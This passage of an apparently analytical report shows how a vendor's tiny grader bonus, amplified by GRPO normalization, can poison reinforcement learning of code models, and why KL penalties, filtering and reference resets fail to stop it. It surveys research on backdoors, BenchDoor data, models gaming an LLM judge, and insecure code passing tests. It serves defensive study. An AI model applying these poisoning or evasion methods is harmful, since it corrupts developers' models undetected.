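| Bonus inside the vendor's score | Agreement on which programs pass | Yes |
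| Rejection of correct programs that use A | Disagreement, mostly early in training | Yes |
| Task that only B solves | Agreement | No |
| Files or tools that make B more successful | Agreement | No |

If the developer rewards only rollouts that every grader accepts, and the vendor's grader is one of them, the vendor can still deny reward to correct programs that use A by rejecting them. The bonus can also remain if the developer uses the trusted graders only to block incorrect programs and otherwise uses the vendor's score as the reward.

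Replacing the score only some of the time may not remove the habit either. Egashira and colleagues alternated a perfect grader with flawed ones, including the one that accepted any arithmetic answer containing a particular word. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten mostly restored performance when the flawed grader had only stalled progress, but they needed the perfect grader on every second step when the flawed one had made performance collapse. But in most cases the models kept the behavior that the flawed grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The behavior earned a reward on the steps scored by the flawed grader and didn't lower the reward on the others.

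To fully replace the vendor's scoring, the developer has to write a new scoring script and also write or verify any tests or answer key it uses. If the script relies on the vendor's unverified tests or answers, the vendor can still cause correct solutions to be rejected. Writing or verifying these materials repeats part of the work the developer paid for.

### The claim that GRPO is robust by construction

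Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that GRPO with rule-based rewards is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". An attacker can poison reinforcement learning from human feedback by flipping the labels that record which of two answers people preferred, but GRPO with rule-based rewards doesn't use these labels.

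The claim is correct for preference labels, but it doesn't show that GRPO is safe from poisoning in general. GRPO's safety also depends on trustworthy prompts, environment files and grading rules, which Sanderson and colleagues assume without testing. They mention the attack by Blagoev and colleagues but set it aside because they assume centralized training with a trusted compute provider. An environment can be poisoned even under that assumption, because the vendor doesn't need access to the developer's computers. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor through prompts alone, which is a direct counterexample to the broader claim that GRPO is safe from poisoning.

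Sanderson and colleagues' experiments give another reason not to judge one stage of training in isolation. They planted a backdoor through supervised training and found that later training on clean preference data reduced its success rate to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference data used for reinforcement learning also had little effect by itself. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked in all but the smallest of the four models they tested. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, clean GRPO did not suppress the backdoor, perhaps because the reward measured only task completion, whereas Sanderson and colleagues' preference data favored harmless answers.

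### Why a developer would keep a poisoned environment

A poisoned environment has no effect unless the developer trains on it, and a developer may well decide whether to do so by checking if it improves the model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned data that passes this check. Their attack, BenchDoor, has to both raise the model's score on a benchmark and plant a backdoor.

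The researchers tested the attack on three language tasks with two small models and five scenarios for how the poisoned data might reach the developer. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%, with 2 to 10% of the data poisoned. Some of the largest gains came from training on the benchmark's own test questions, which inflates scores even without poison. In the scenario closest to buying an environment, the attacker supplies only training data and leaves the benchmark alone. Scores there rose by 2.3 to 37.3 percentage points, and the attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time. A filter for unnatural text caught 2.8% of the poisoned inputs on one task and none on the other two, because the poisoned inputs read more smoothly than the clean ones.

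These results also come from supervised training. When Wu and colleagues switched to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, benchmark scores still rose but the attack success rate was at most 30%. They did not try reinforcement learning with graded tasks. They also did not measure whether real developers would adopt the data, which may also depend on its price and the provider's reputation.

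## How training amplifies a small bonus

The vendor's bonus for library B can be very small because GRPO scales rewards according to how much they vary within a group. When every program in a group is correct, only the bonus makes their rewards differ, so GRPO scales it up to the size of an ordinary task reward.

### The advantage formula

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, defines the advantage of rollout i in a group with rewards r₁ to rₙ as

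Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The numerator is the rollout's reward minus its group's average, and the denominator is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, whether their rewards differ a lot or a little.

If one of eight correct programs uses B, it earns 1 + e, where e is the bonus, and the other seven earn 1. The mean is 1 + e/8, so the program with B is 7e/8 above it and the others are e/8 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, (√7/8)e or about 0.33e, gives the program with B an advantage of √7, about +2.65, and each of the others −1/√7, about −0.38. The bonus cancels in this division, so bonuses of 0.01 and 0.0001 produce the same advantages.

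GRPO gives exactly the same advantages when one program in a group of eight is correct and the other seven fail, so it pushes the model toward B as hard as toward the only working solution to a difficult task. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the better rollout gets the same advantage whatever its margin.

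The cancellation weakens when the bonus is extremely small, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical constant of one millionth, the advantage falls by half only when the bonus is down to about three millionths. Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, which changes the advantages to +2.47 and −0.35.

### Why the effect grows as the model improves

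The bonus matters far less when some programs fail. Suppose four of the eight are correct and one of those four earns a bonus of 0.01. The difference between passing and failing then accounts for nearly all the spread in rewards, and the standard deviation is about 0.5. The program with B gets an advantage of 1.015 and the other correct programs get 0.995, a gap of only 0.02. When all eight programs were correct, the gap was 3.02, about 150 times as large. A single failure causes most of this drop, since the gap is already only 0.03 when seven of the eight are correct.

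The strength of the poison therefore depends on how often all the programs in a group pass. The table assumes that the policy uses B in 1% of its programs and that programs with A pass as often as programs with B.

| Programs that pass | Groups of eight in which all pass | Groups in which all pass and at least one uses B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 43% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 92% | 7.1% |

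As the pass rate rises from 60 to 99%, groups that strongly favor B become about 55 times as common. Early in training, the much larger differences between success and failure obscure the bonus, but it dominates once the model has mostly mastered the task. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, includes measurements of this growing mastery. In its training runs on mathematics problems, the share of prompts that the model answered correctly every time kept rising.

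### Evidence that the cancellation affects training

The claims so far about the bonus follow from the formula, which determines the advantages but not how much training changes a real model. Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same cancellation in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* and caution that the size of an update also depends on the model's gradients, on limits placed on each update, and on the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from an earlier model.

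Their own experiments used a harmless version of the bonus. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without telling it the answers. The main reward was for agreeing with the majority of eight responses. They then raised or lowered each response's reward by at most 0.05 for its style of reasoning, which they judged from how the model's uncertainty varied along the response. When all eight responses agree, the main reward has no effect, so the model learns only from the style adjustment. With this adjustment, the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher than with the majority reward alone.

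Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation in groups where every attempt failed. The same algebra applies to these groups, because it requires only that all the task rewards in a group be equal. Wang trained language model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and gave them a small extra reward for predicting their next observation, with a coefficient of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. The largest advantages in failed groups were between 7 and 9 at all three coefficients, with no trend. They could exceed 2.65 because the software compared up to 200 steps at a time instead of a few whole attempts.

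All three agents ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without the extra reward. They had learned to stay in situations they could predict. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in failed groups fell to about 0.1 and the agent completed 51.6% of its tasks.

This is good evidence that the division can turn a negligible reward into a dominant one. Wang's extra reward drew the agent away from its task, but a program can use B and still work, so a bonus for B would probably change a coding model's habits without making it collapse or lose accuracy.

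Developers have also met this problem with rewards they chose themselves. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a modified form of GRPO, and an appendix explains what happens when the reward combines accuracy with length or format. If all the answers in a group are equally accurate, the length or format reward determines the advantages, so GRPO may penalize a correct answer for being long or reward a wrong one for being short. The researchers therefore used pass-or-fail rewards whenever possible. The appendix does not measure how much this effect changes a trained model.

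### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the three methods differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation.

Without the division, the bonus keeps its original size. If e is 0.01, the one program with B in a group of eight correct programs has an advantage of 0.00875, about 300 times smaller than under GRPO. The gap between B and A is 0.01 however many programs pass, and the gap between passing and failing is always about 1, so groups in which every program passes no longer amplify the bonus.

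The bonus still has some force. The developer's task reward does not oppose B, so even a weak push can add up over a long training run. The attacker could also increase the bonus, but a larger bonus is easier to notice in the scores. The optimizer may also make up part of the difference. AdamW, which the DAPO team used, scales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients, so it could enlarge a weak but steady push toward B once the task supplies little signal. Wang's result suggests that dropping the division can be enough protection in practice, but that agent had a task reward to pull it back.

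Even without attackers, developers have reasons to drop the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division amplifies noise on prompts whose rewards barely vary. In one of Wang's control runs, the extra reward was random noise with the same variance as the prediction reward, and the agent's success rate fell to 23.4%.

### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO keeps the division but discards prompts on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, because those groups give no training signal about accuracy. It continues sampling prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to DAPO's other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, so developers have a good reason to use it.

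Whether this step blocks the poison depends on how the developer defines a uniform group. The DAPO formula counts correct answers, even though the system's reward also includes a penalty for excessive length. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes a different sampling method, describes DAPO as discarding groups with uniform rewards. The two descriptions are equivalent when the reward is only pass or fail. But if all eight programs in a group are correct and one earns a bonus, a filter based on accuracy removes the group, while a filter based on total reward keeps it because the rewards are not all equal.

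The second filter is worse than no filter because it discards the unanimous groups in which nobody used B and keeps those in which somebody did, so poisoned groups take up more of each batch. If 90% of programs pass and 1% use B, all-correct groups containing B rise from 3.3% of groups before filtering to 5.5% of the batch. At a pass rate of 99%, they rise from 7.1% to 48%. These figures assume the whole batch comes from the poisoned environment, and including clean environments would lower them.

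The accuracy verdicts must also come from a grader the developer trusts. If a vendor's grader rejected some correct programs that use A, an all-correct group could look mixed, and the filter would keep it.

Even a filter based on trusted accuracy leaves the bonus in place in groups where some attempts fail and others succeed, though there it gives an advantage of only 0.02 or 0.03. In Wang's roughly comparable experiments, discarding the groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse, but the agent completed 39.6% of its tasks, about 10 percentage points below the agent that never had the extra reward. Wang attributes the shortfall to the data lost to filtering and to the remaining pressure in mixed groups.

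### From a rare choice to a habit

A single update changes the model very little, but the changes compound. The odds of B are the share of programs that use B divided by the share that use A, and they start at 1 to 99. In a simplified model where the library is the only choice, each update multiplies these odds by some factor. If that factor is 1.02, the odds double about every 35 updates, and seven doublings take B from 1% of programs to 56%.

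In practice the factor would not stay constant, because GRPO can compare B with A only in groups that contain both. When B's share is 1%, about 8% of groups of eight include at least one program that uses it. At 10%, 57% do, so B's share grows faster. Near the end, A is the rare library, and in a group of seven programs with B and one with A, the program with A gets an advantage of −2.65. Once every program uses B, they all earn the same bonus, so it no longer affects the advantages. Removing the bonus at that point would not bring A back, because programs using either library would score the same.

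Clipping slows the early growth. In each round of updates, GRPO gains nothing from raising the probability of a sampled word or symbol past a limit, usually 20% above its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The DAPO paper notes that this lets a choice with a probability of 1% rise to only about 1.2%, while hardly limiting one with a probability of 90%. A choice that started at 1% and rose by the full 20% each round would still pass 50% after 22 rounds. DAPO raises the limit to 28% so that rare but useful choices can spread faster, which would shorten this to 16 rounds, but the higher limit helps a rare poisoned choice just as much. Real training normally moves much more slowly than these limits allow.

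This amplification doesn't work on a behavior that the policy never produces. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) show in *RL in Name Only?* that with pass-or-fail rewards, and under some simplifying assumptions, GRPO reduces to a form of supervised training on the model's own outputs, weighted by whether the grader accepted them. A bonus for a program that the model never wrote therefore has no direct effect.

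A language model almost always gives an unlikely output some probability, but it may be too small to help the attacker. If the policy used B in one program in a million, 10,000 groups of eight would have only about an 8% chance of containing even one example. Training on other programs might make B more likely, since all outputs depend on the same weights, but the attacker can't rely on that. Documentation and existing code that steer the policy toward B are a more dependable way to produce the first examples, which the bonus can then amplify.

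### Training tends to settle on one style

Reinforcement learning often narrows a model's range of correct solutions even without an added bonus. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a Qwen-2.5 model's correct answers before and after GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, one measure of diversity fell from 0.59 to 0.38. It also fell on the other five benchmarks, though only from 0.48 to 0.44 on a much harder set of olympiad problems.

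Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute this narrowing to continued training on problems the model can already solve. These further updates concentrate probability on the solutions the model happens to sample most, without expanding what it can solve. The random effects on a choice such as A or B cancel on average across training runs, but in any one run they can give one option a lasting lead.

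*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers trained language models from scratch to know exactly which solution styles each model had seen. The training data included three sets of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM solutions are short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special markers, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary prose. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked which style the models used.

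In nearly every run, one style took over within the first pass through the problems. One model with 150 million parameters, trained on two of the sets, began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. It soon wrote almost only TinyGSM solutions, which were more accurate. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data. The new model started with a similar mix of styles, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 style took over. Its final accuracy was lower than the first model's.

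Larger models with 1 billion parameters behaved differently, and one of them settled on prose even though prose was its rarest style at the start and TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. Most of these experiments used PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO is based on, but GRPO also converged on one style. Training with GRPO was less stable, and in one run the model seemed about to settle on prose before it switched to TinyGSM.

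Much of the shift was ordinary learning, because these styles differed in accuracy. Another result is closer to the library case. A model trained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the text that introduces each function. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind, although both work equally well in Python and the reward depended only on the answer.

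Zhao and colleagues show that a model can abandon its most common style within one pass through the data, and that a change in its earlier training can reverse which style wins. They did not add a bonus for any style, so their experiments do not show how large a bonus would have to be to determine the winner. If a model is going to settle on one library anyway, a small bonus may be enough to make it settle on B. But B starts at 1%, far below the 28% from which TinyGSM recovered, and a model that concentrates on its most common solutions may stop using B before the bonus has much effect.

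## What a KL penalty can and cannot hold back

Many developers discourage a policy from changing too much by subtracting a KL penalty from its reward. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have shifted from those of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Because the reference policy uses library B in only 1% of its programs, using it more often increases the penalty, which counteracts the attacker's bonus. Whether the penalty outweighs the bonus depends on their relative sizes and on whether GRPO rescales the bonus first.

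### The penalized objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the developer wants the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

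The best policy under this objective is the reference policy with each output reweighted by its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives the formula.

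With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each program a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). Suppose a correct program earns 1 with library A and 1 + e with library B. Dividing B's probability by A's cancels the normalizing constant Z and the task reward, so the bonus multiplies the reference model's odds of B over A by exp(e/β).

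With a bonus of 0.01 and a β of 0.04, B's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.25), or 1.28, and its share goes from 1% to about 1.3%. With the same bonus and a β of 0.001, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and B's share reaches about 99.6%. A β of 0.04 was the default in TRL, a popular training library, in early 2025, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes using 0.001 to train on grade-school math problems.

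An attacker needs a bonus of β × ln 99, or about 4.6β, to bring B to half of all programs. That is 0.18 when β is 0.04, which a developer could easily see in the scores, but only 0.0046 when β is 0.001. But even a β of 0.04 doesn't stop every poison. If the vendor's grader randomly rejects 20% of correct programs that use A, B has an expected advantage of 0.2, and its share at the optimum is about 60%.

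### How normalization weakens the penalty

These calculations use the rewards as the graders issue them, but GRPO first divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation. When every program in a group passes, this cancels the size of the bonus. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that for large groups, dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. When every program passes, σ is proportional to the bonus, so a smaller bonus weakens the penalty by the same proportion.

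Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens when rewards take only two values. If a share p of outputs earns the higher reward, a fully optimized round of GRPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better-rewarded output by

exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))).

Mroueh's two values stand for right and wrong answers, but the formula applies equally to correct programs with and without a bonus. The bonus e does not appear in the formula. The square root is at most 1/2, so when β is 0.04 the exponent is at least 50, and B takes over almost completely.

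Vojnovic and Yun reached nearly the same result for the penalty that GRPO implementations use, which behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. This version penalizes abandoning A completely, but at a β of 0.04, B still ends up with at least 99.8% of programs for very large groups and 96% for groups of two, however small the bonus. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes a proof for the swapped penalty with any number of strategies. The other strategies' combined share is at most β divided by the best-rewarded strategy's lead in reward, so it shrinks toward zero as the penalty weakens.

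When some programs fail, GRPO amplifies the bonus only in groups where every program passes. The table shows where B's share would settle if the pass rate stayed fixed, with groups of eight, a bonus of 0.01, a β of 0.04 and the ordinary KL penalty.

| Programs that pass | B's share without the division | B's share with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% | about 8% |
| 70% | 1.3% | about 43% |
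| 80% | 1.3% | more than 99.9% |

These are endpoints, and training may stop long before it reaches them. Mroueh trained a small model on grade-school math with a β of 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the problems. The formula puts the endpoint near 100% for any problem the model could solve even 1% of the time. But some experiments come close to their predicted endpoints. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, a 9-billion-parameter model trained in a simple test environment with a bonus for diverse answers ended within one percentage point of the calculated values.

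### The cost of switching libraries

If the reference policy uses B 1% of the time, a policy that always uses B has a KL divergence from it of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats per response. At a β of 0.04, the KL penalty is 0.18, about 18 times a reward bonus of 0.01. At a β of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0046, less than half the bonus.

The KL divergence barely grows with the length of the program, because once a program has loaded B, the reference policy would also go on to call B's functions. Spread over 1,000 tokens (the words and symbols the model writes), 4.6 nats is only 0.0046 per token. By contrast, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a model's whole line of reasoning collapses into a fixed pattern, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of that reasoning. The penalty is therefore better at preventing a general breakdown than at preventing one changed choice.

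A backdoor is even harder to detect from the average divergence. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand and the policy switches to B only on those prompts, the average rises by 4.6/1,000, or about 0.005 nats per response, which ordinary variation between batches could easily hide. But on a prompt with the trigger, the KL term still penalizes the full 4.6 nats and the policy still receives the full bonus, so the optimum there is the same as if the trigger were common.

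### Why distance does not separate good changes from bad ones

Suppose the reference policy solves a difficult problem in 1% of its attempts, and training raises that to 100%. This improvement also adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, the same as switching every program to B. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual estimate of the divergence is never negative, so it always penalizes a deviation, including one that helped the rollout succeed.

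With unnormalized rewards, the size of the reward can still separate solving the hard problem from switching to B. At a β of 0.04, solving the hard problem raises the average reward by 0.99 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.18, while switching to B incurs the same penalty but raises the average reward by only 0.01. The optimal policy therefore solves the hard problem and makes almost no shift toward B. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes this distinction in groups where every answer is correct, so the bonus there counts as much as solving a hard problem.

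A stronger KL penalty can restore some protection, but it also slows useful learning. Developers who keep the penalty often do so for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO without the penalty collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards, with errors rising during training. Mohsin and colleagues needed a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2 in their sycophancy experiments because the policy collapsed at lower values.

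### Catastrophic Goodhart

The most pessimistic theoretical result about KL penalties comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the paper, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the measured reward as an output's true usefulness plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the policy useful.

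How much a KL penalty can hold back depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Its errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. In that case, some policies stay very close to the original model in KL divergence and are no more useful than it, yet earn an arbitrarily high average reward. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output that the reward model hugely overrates.

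Suppose the reference policy produces a reward error above t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then average 1,500. Raising their probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of errors above one million to one in a million adds about as much reward, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't rule out these policies, because their divergence can be made arbitrarily small.

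If the rewards are light-tailed, a small divergence can increase the reward only slightly. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the usefulness are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the best policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. They tested two open reward models on random text and on text written by a language model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have diverged by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward.

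A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so it can't take the extreme values that this failure requires. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Capped bonuses are also bounded, as are GRPO's advantages, which can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight. But their result doesn't cover which library the policy uses. A program with B is as useful as one with A by every grader's measure, so the poison can succeed while usefulness stays high. The positive result doesn't apply to pass-or-fail tasks either, since usefulness there can't exceed 1.

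The paper also mentions that developers often adjust β during training to keep the average KL divergence near a target. A backdoor that adds 0.005 nats to this average would hardly affect the adjustment.

### Training without the penalty

Several recent training methods omit the KL penalty. *DCPO* (2025) describes one such method and notes that DAPO also has no penalty. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that a model learning long chains of reasoning can benefit from moving far from its starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two available processors.

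Without a penalty (β = 0), a policy that maximizes its reward uses B every time, however small the bonus. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model.

Some of these recipes also do not divide by the standard deviation, and neither do Aryabhata 2 and the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). The bonus then keeps its small original size, but nothing pulls the policy back toward A. Olmo 3 also filters groups by total reward, so groups of all-correct answers stay in the batch if some of them earn the bonus. Whether B takes over under these recipes depends on how long training lasts and how strongly other tasks favor A.

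### Gradient regularization

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. The gradient gives the direction and steepness of the next update. They argue that a hacked reward often sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change in the model or its output lowers the reward. Penalizing steep gradients favors flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate. The method computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again to estimate how quickly it changes. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

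Two Qwen 2.5 models were trained on grade-school math with either a fixed-rule grader or a small language model as judge. The table gives their accuracy on test problems, which before training was 3.0% for the smaller model and 37.5% for the larger one.

| Training method | Rule-based grader, 0.5B / 1.5B parameters | Language model judge, 0.5B / 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 52.1% / 72.9% | 20.7% / 1.9% |
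| KL penalty | 44.2% / 72.4% | 24.2% / 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% / 75.7% | 41.0% / 67.8% |

Without regularization, a model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The experiments with the rule-based grader are closer to the library case, because their reward combined correctness with a smaller reward for format. The unregularized 0.5B model focused too much on format. Gradient regularization improved its accuracy but made its formatting slightly worse, so it may also reduce a model's focus on an easy bonus.

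Ackermann and colleagues' method may not stop the poison, however. Almost any correct program that uses B earns the bonus, so the bonus probably creates a flat region of the reward. They warn that their method could favor a region that is flat but wrong, though they did not observe this in their experiments, which included no deliberate poisoning.

### References that move with the policy

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. On a summarization task judged by a separate reward model, resets raised one model's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% but made almost no difference for another model.

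Resetting the reference also lets the effect of a small bonus accumulate, because the penalty no longer counts drift from earlier stages. Ackermann and colleagues show that, if each stage reaches its optimum, training through i stages with resets gives the same policy as a single stage with β divided by i. With unnormalized rewards, a bonus of 0.01 and a β of 0.04, one stage raises B's share from 1% to 1.3%. After 40 stages, the effective β is 0.001 and B's share is 99.6%. The moving-average reference in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) should have a similar weakness, because it also follows the policy. *expo* (2026) proposes adjusting the strength of the penalty during training, which would protect against a small bonus only while β stayed large.

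Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, use the reference model to edit each of the policy's responses. It repeats whatever is correct and fixes errors with as few changes as possible. The policy then learns to imitate the edited version, but only if that version earns a higher reward than the original. On four sets of Python problems, the trained model solved an average of 33.0% on the first attempt, compared with 29.3% for DAPO and 25.2% before training. Training took 48% longer than with DAPO.

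This editor would not remove the library poison. On coding tasks, it is instructed to copy any program with full marks exactly, and a program that uses B gets full marks. Even if it replaced B with A, the method would discard the edit, because losing the bonus would lower the score. Ma and colleagues tested whether their method kept training stable and improved coding, but they did not test it against a poisoned reward.

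## Insecure code that passes its tests

Library B does no harm until someone changes it, but some other unchecked choices make a program unsafe as soon as it runs, and ordinary tests miss most of those too. A functional test runs a program on the kind of input normal users supply and compares the result with the right answer. A security weakness usually shows only on input an attacker has designed to cause trouble, and few test suites include such input.

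### Ordinary and hostile inputs

Suppose the sales program gets a new feature that looks up a customer's orders by name, using a database query written in SQL. The simplest way to build the query is to join its opening text, whatever the user typed, and a closing quotation mark into one string. A safer way, the parameterized query, sends the query and the name to the database separately, so that the database always treats the name as data. Both versions return the same orders for the name Smith. But if a user types a quotation mark followed by more SQL into the joined version, the database runs that SQL as instructions, and the user may be able to read or delete other customers' orders. Programmers call this weakness SQL injection.

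Both versions would pass any number of tests that use ordinary names, so both belong to the acceptance set. A test that happened to use the name O'Brien would expose the difference, because the apostrophe would break the joined query. But Shi and colleagues found that tests written by language models tend to leave out unusual values.

A developer can also test with hostile inputs, but someone has to think of each attack, and one attack is rarely enough. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI agents repair known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The top three agents' repairs stopped the original attack input more than 97% of the time. Their pass rates fell to between 75 and 82% when the researchers added other inputs that triggered the same fault, and to about half when the repair also had to preserve the program's normal behavior. In an earlier benchmark by Shen and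 colleagues, one agent added a check where a Ruby interpreter crashed, although the mistake was in the compiler. The check stopped that crash, but similar code could still cause the same fault through other routines.

### How often working code is insecure

Models write a lot of insecure code even without an attacker. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities by removing the function, the whole file or a larger part of the repository around each one. Six leading models rewrote the missing code from a description that did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

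GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working programs for 89.1% of the tasks and programs that were both working and secure for 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable. Every task comes from code that once contained a vulnerability, and the researchers favored difficult cases, so this rate doesn't apply to everyday programming.

One of the failures closely resembles the library example. Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of YAML, a common text format for settings. Its code passed the 33 checks the model wrote and all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used the default YAML parser, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser from the same library and passed both sets of tests.

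The models did best on weaknesses that careful programmers avoid anyway. On tasks involving memory errors, 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The models did worst when security depended on a rule missing from the task description, such as which data a reply may reveal. In those cases, 0.7% of attempts both worked and were secure.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between how often their code works and how often it is also secure, but they haven't closed it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 380,800 short programs from 32 models. In all seven model families, the newest model wrote secure working code more often than the oldest, but a gap remained. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that on SusVibes, a benchmark of larger tasks, frontier models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on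 security tests.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined the mistakes themselves, which they call silent failures. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, most of them about writing a secure version of insecure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and put each result through four levels of checks:

| Level | What it checks |
|---|---|
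| 0 | Whether the code is valid Python |
| 1 | Whether it passes the available functional checks |
| 2 | Whether a static analyzer reports a serious weakness |
| 3 | Whether a scoring formula rates the code as easy to exploit, for example because it combines outside input with a dangerous operation |

A result that passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3 was a candidate. The 1,030 usable results included 252 candidates. Manual review confirmed 170 of them, or 16.5% of the usable results, and found that the other 82 were false alarms. The 16.5% is a poor guide to current models, since all seven systems ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers also chose later tasks to find more kinds of failure, and they reviewed only the results that the automatic checks had flagged.

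The agent left out a necessary protection in 48% of the confirmed cases, introduced a new weakness in 31%, and added a protection that an attacker could bypass in 21%. One agent had to repair a program that built a system command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Most of the multi-agent systems included a reviewer model, but in the confirmed cases the reviewer rarely flagged the weakness. A second judge therefore adds little protection if it mainly checks whether the task is complete.

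### Poisoned code completion

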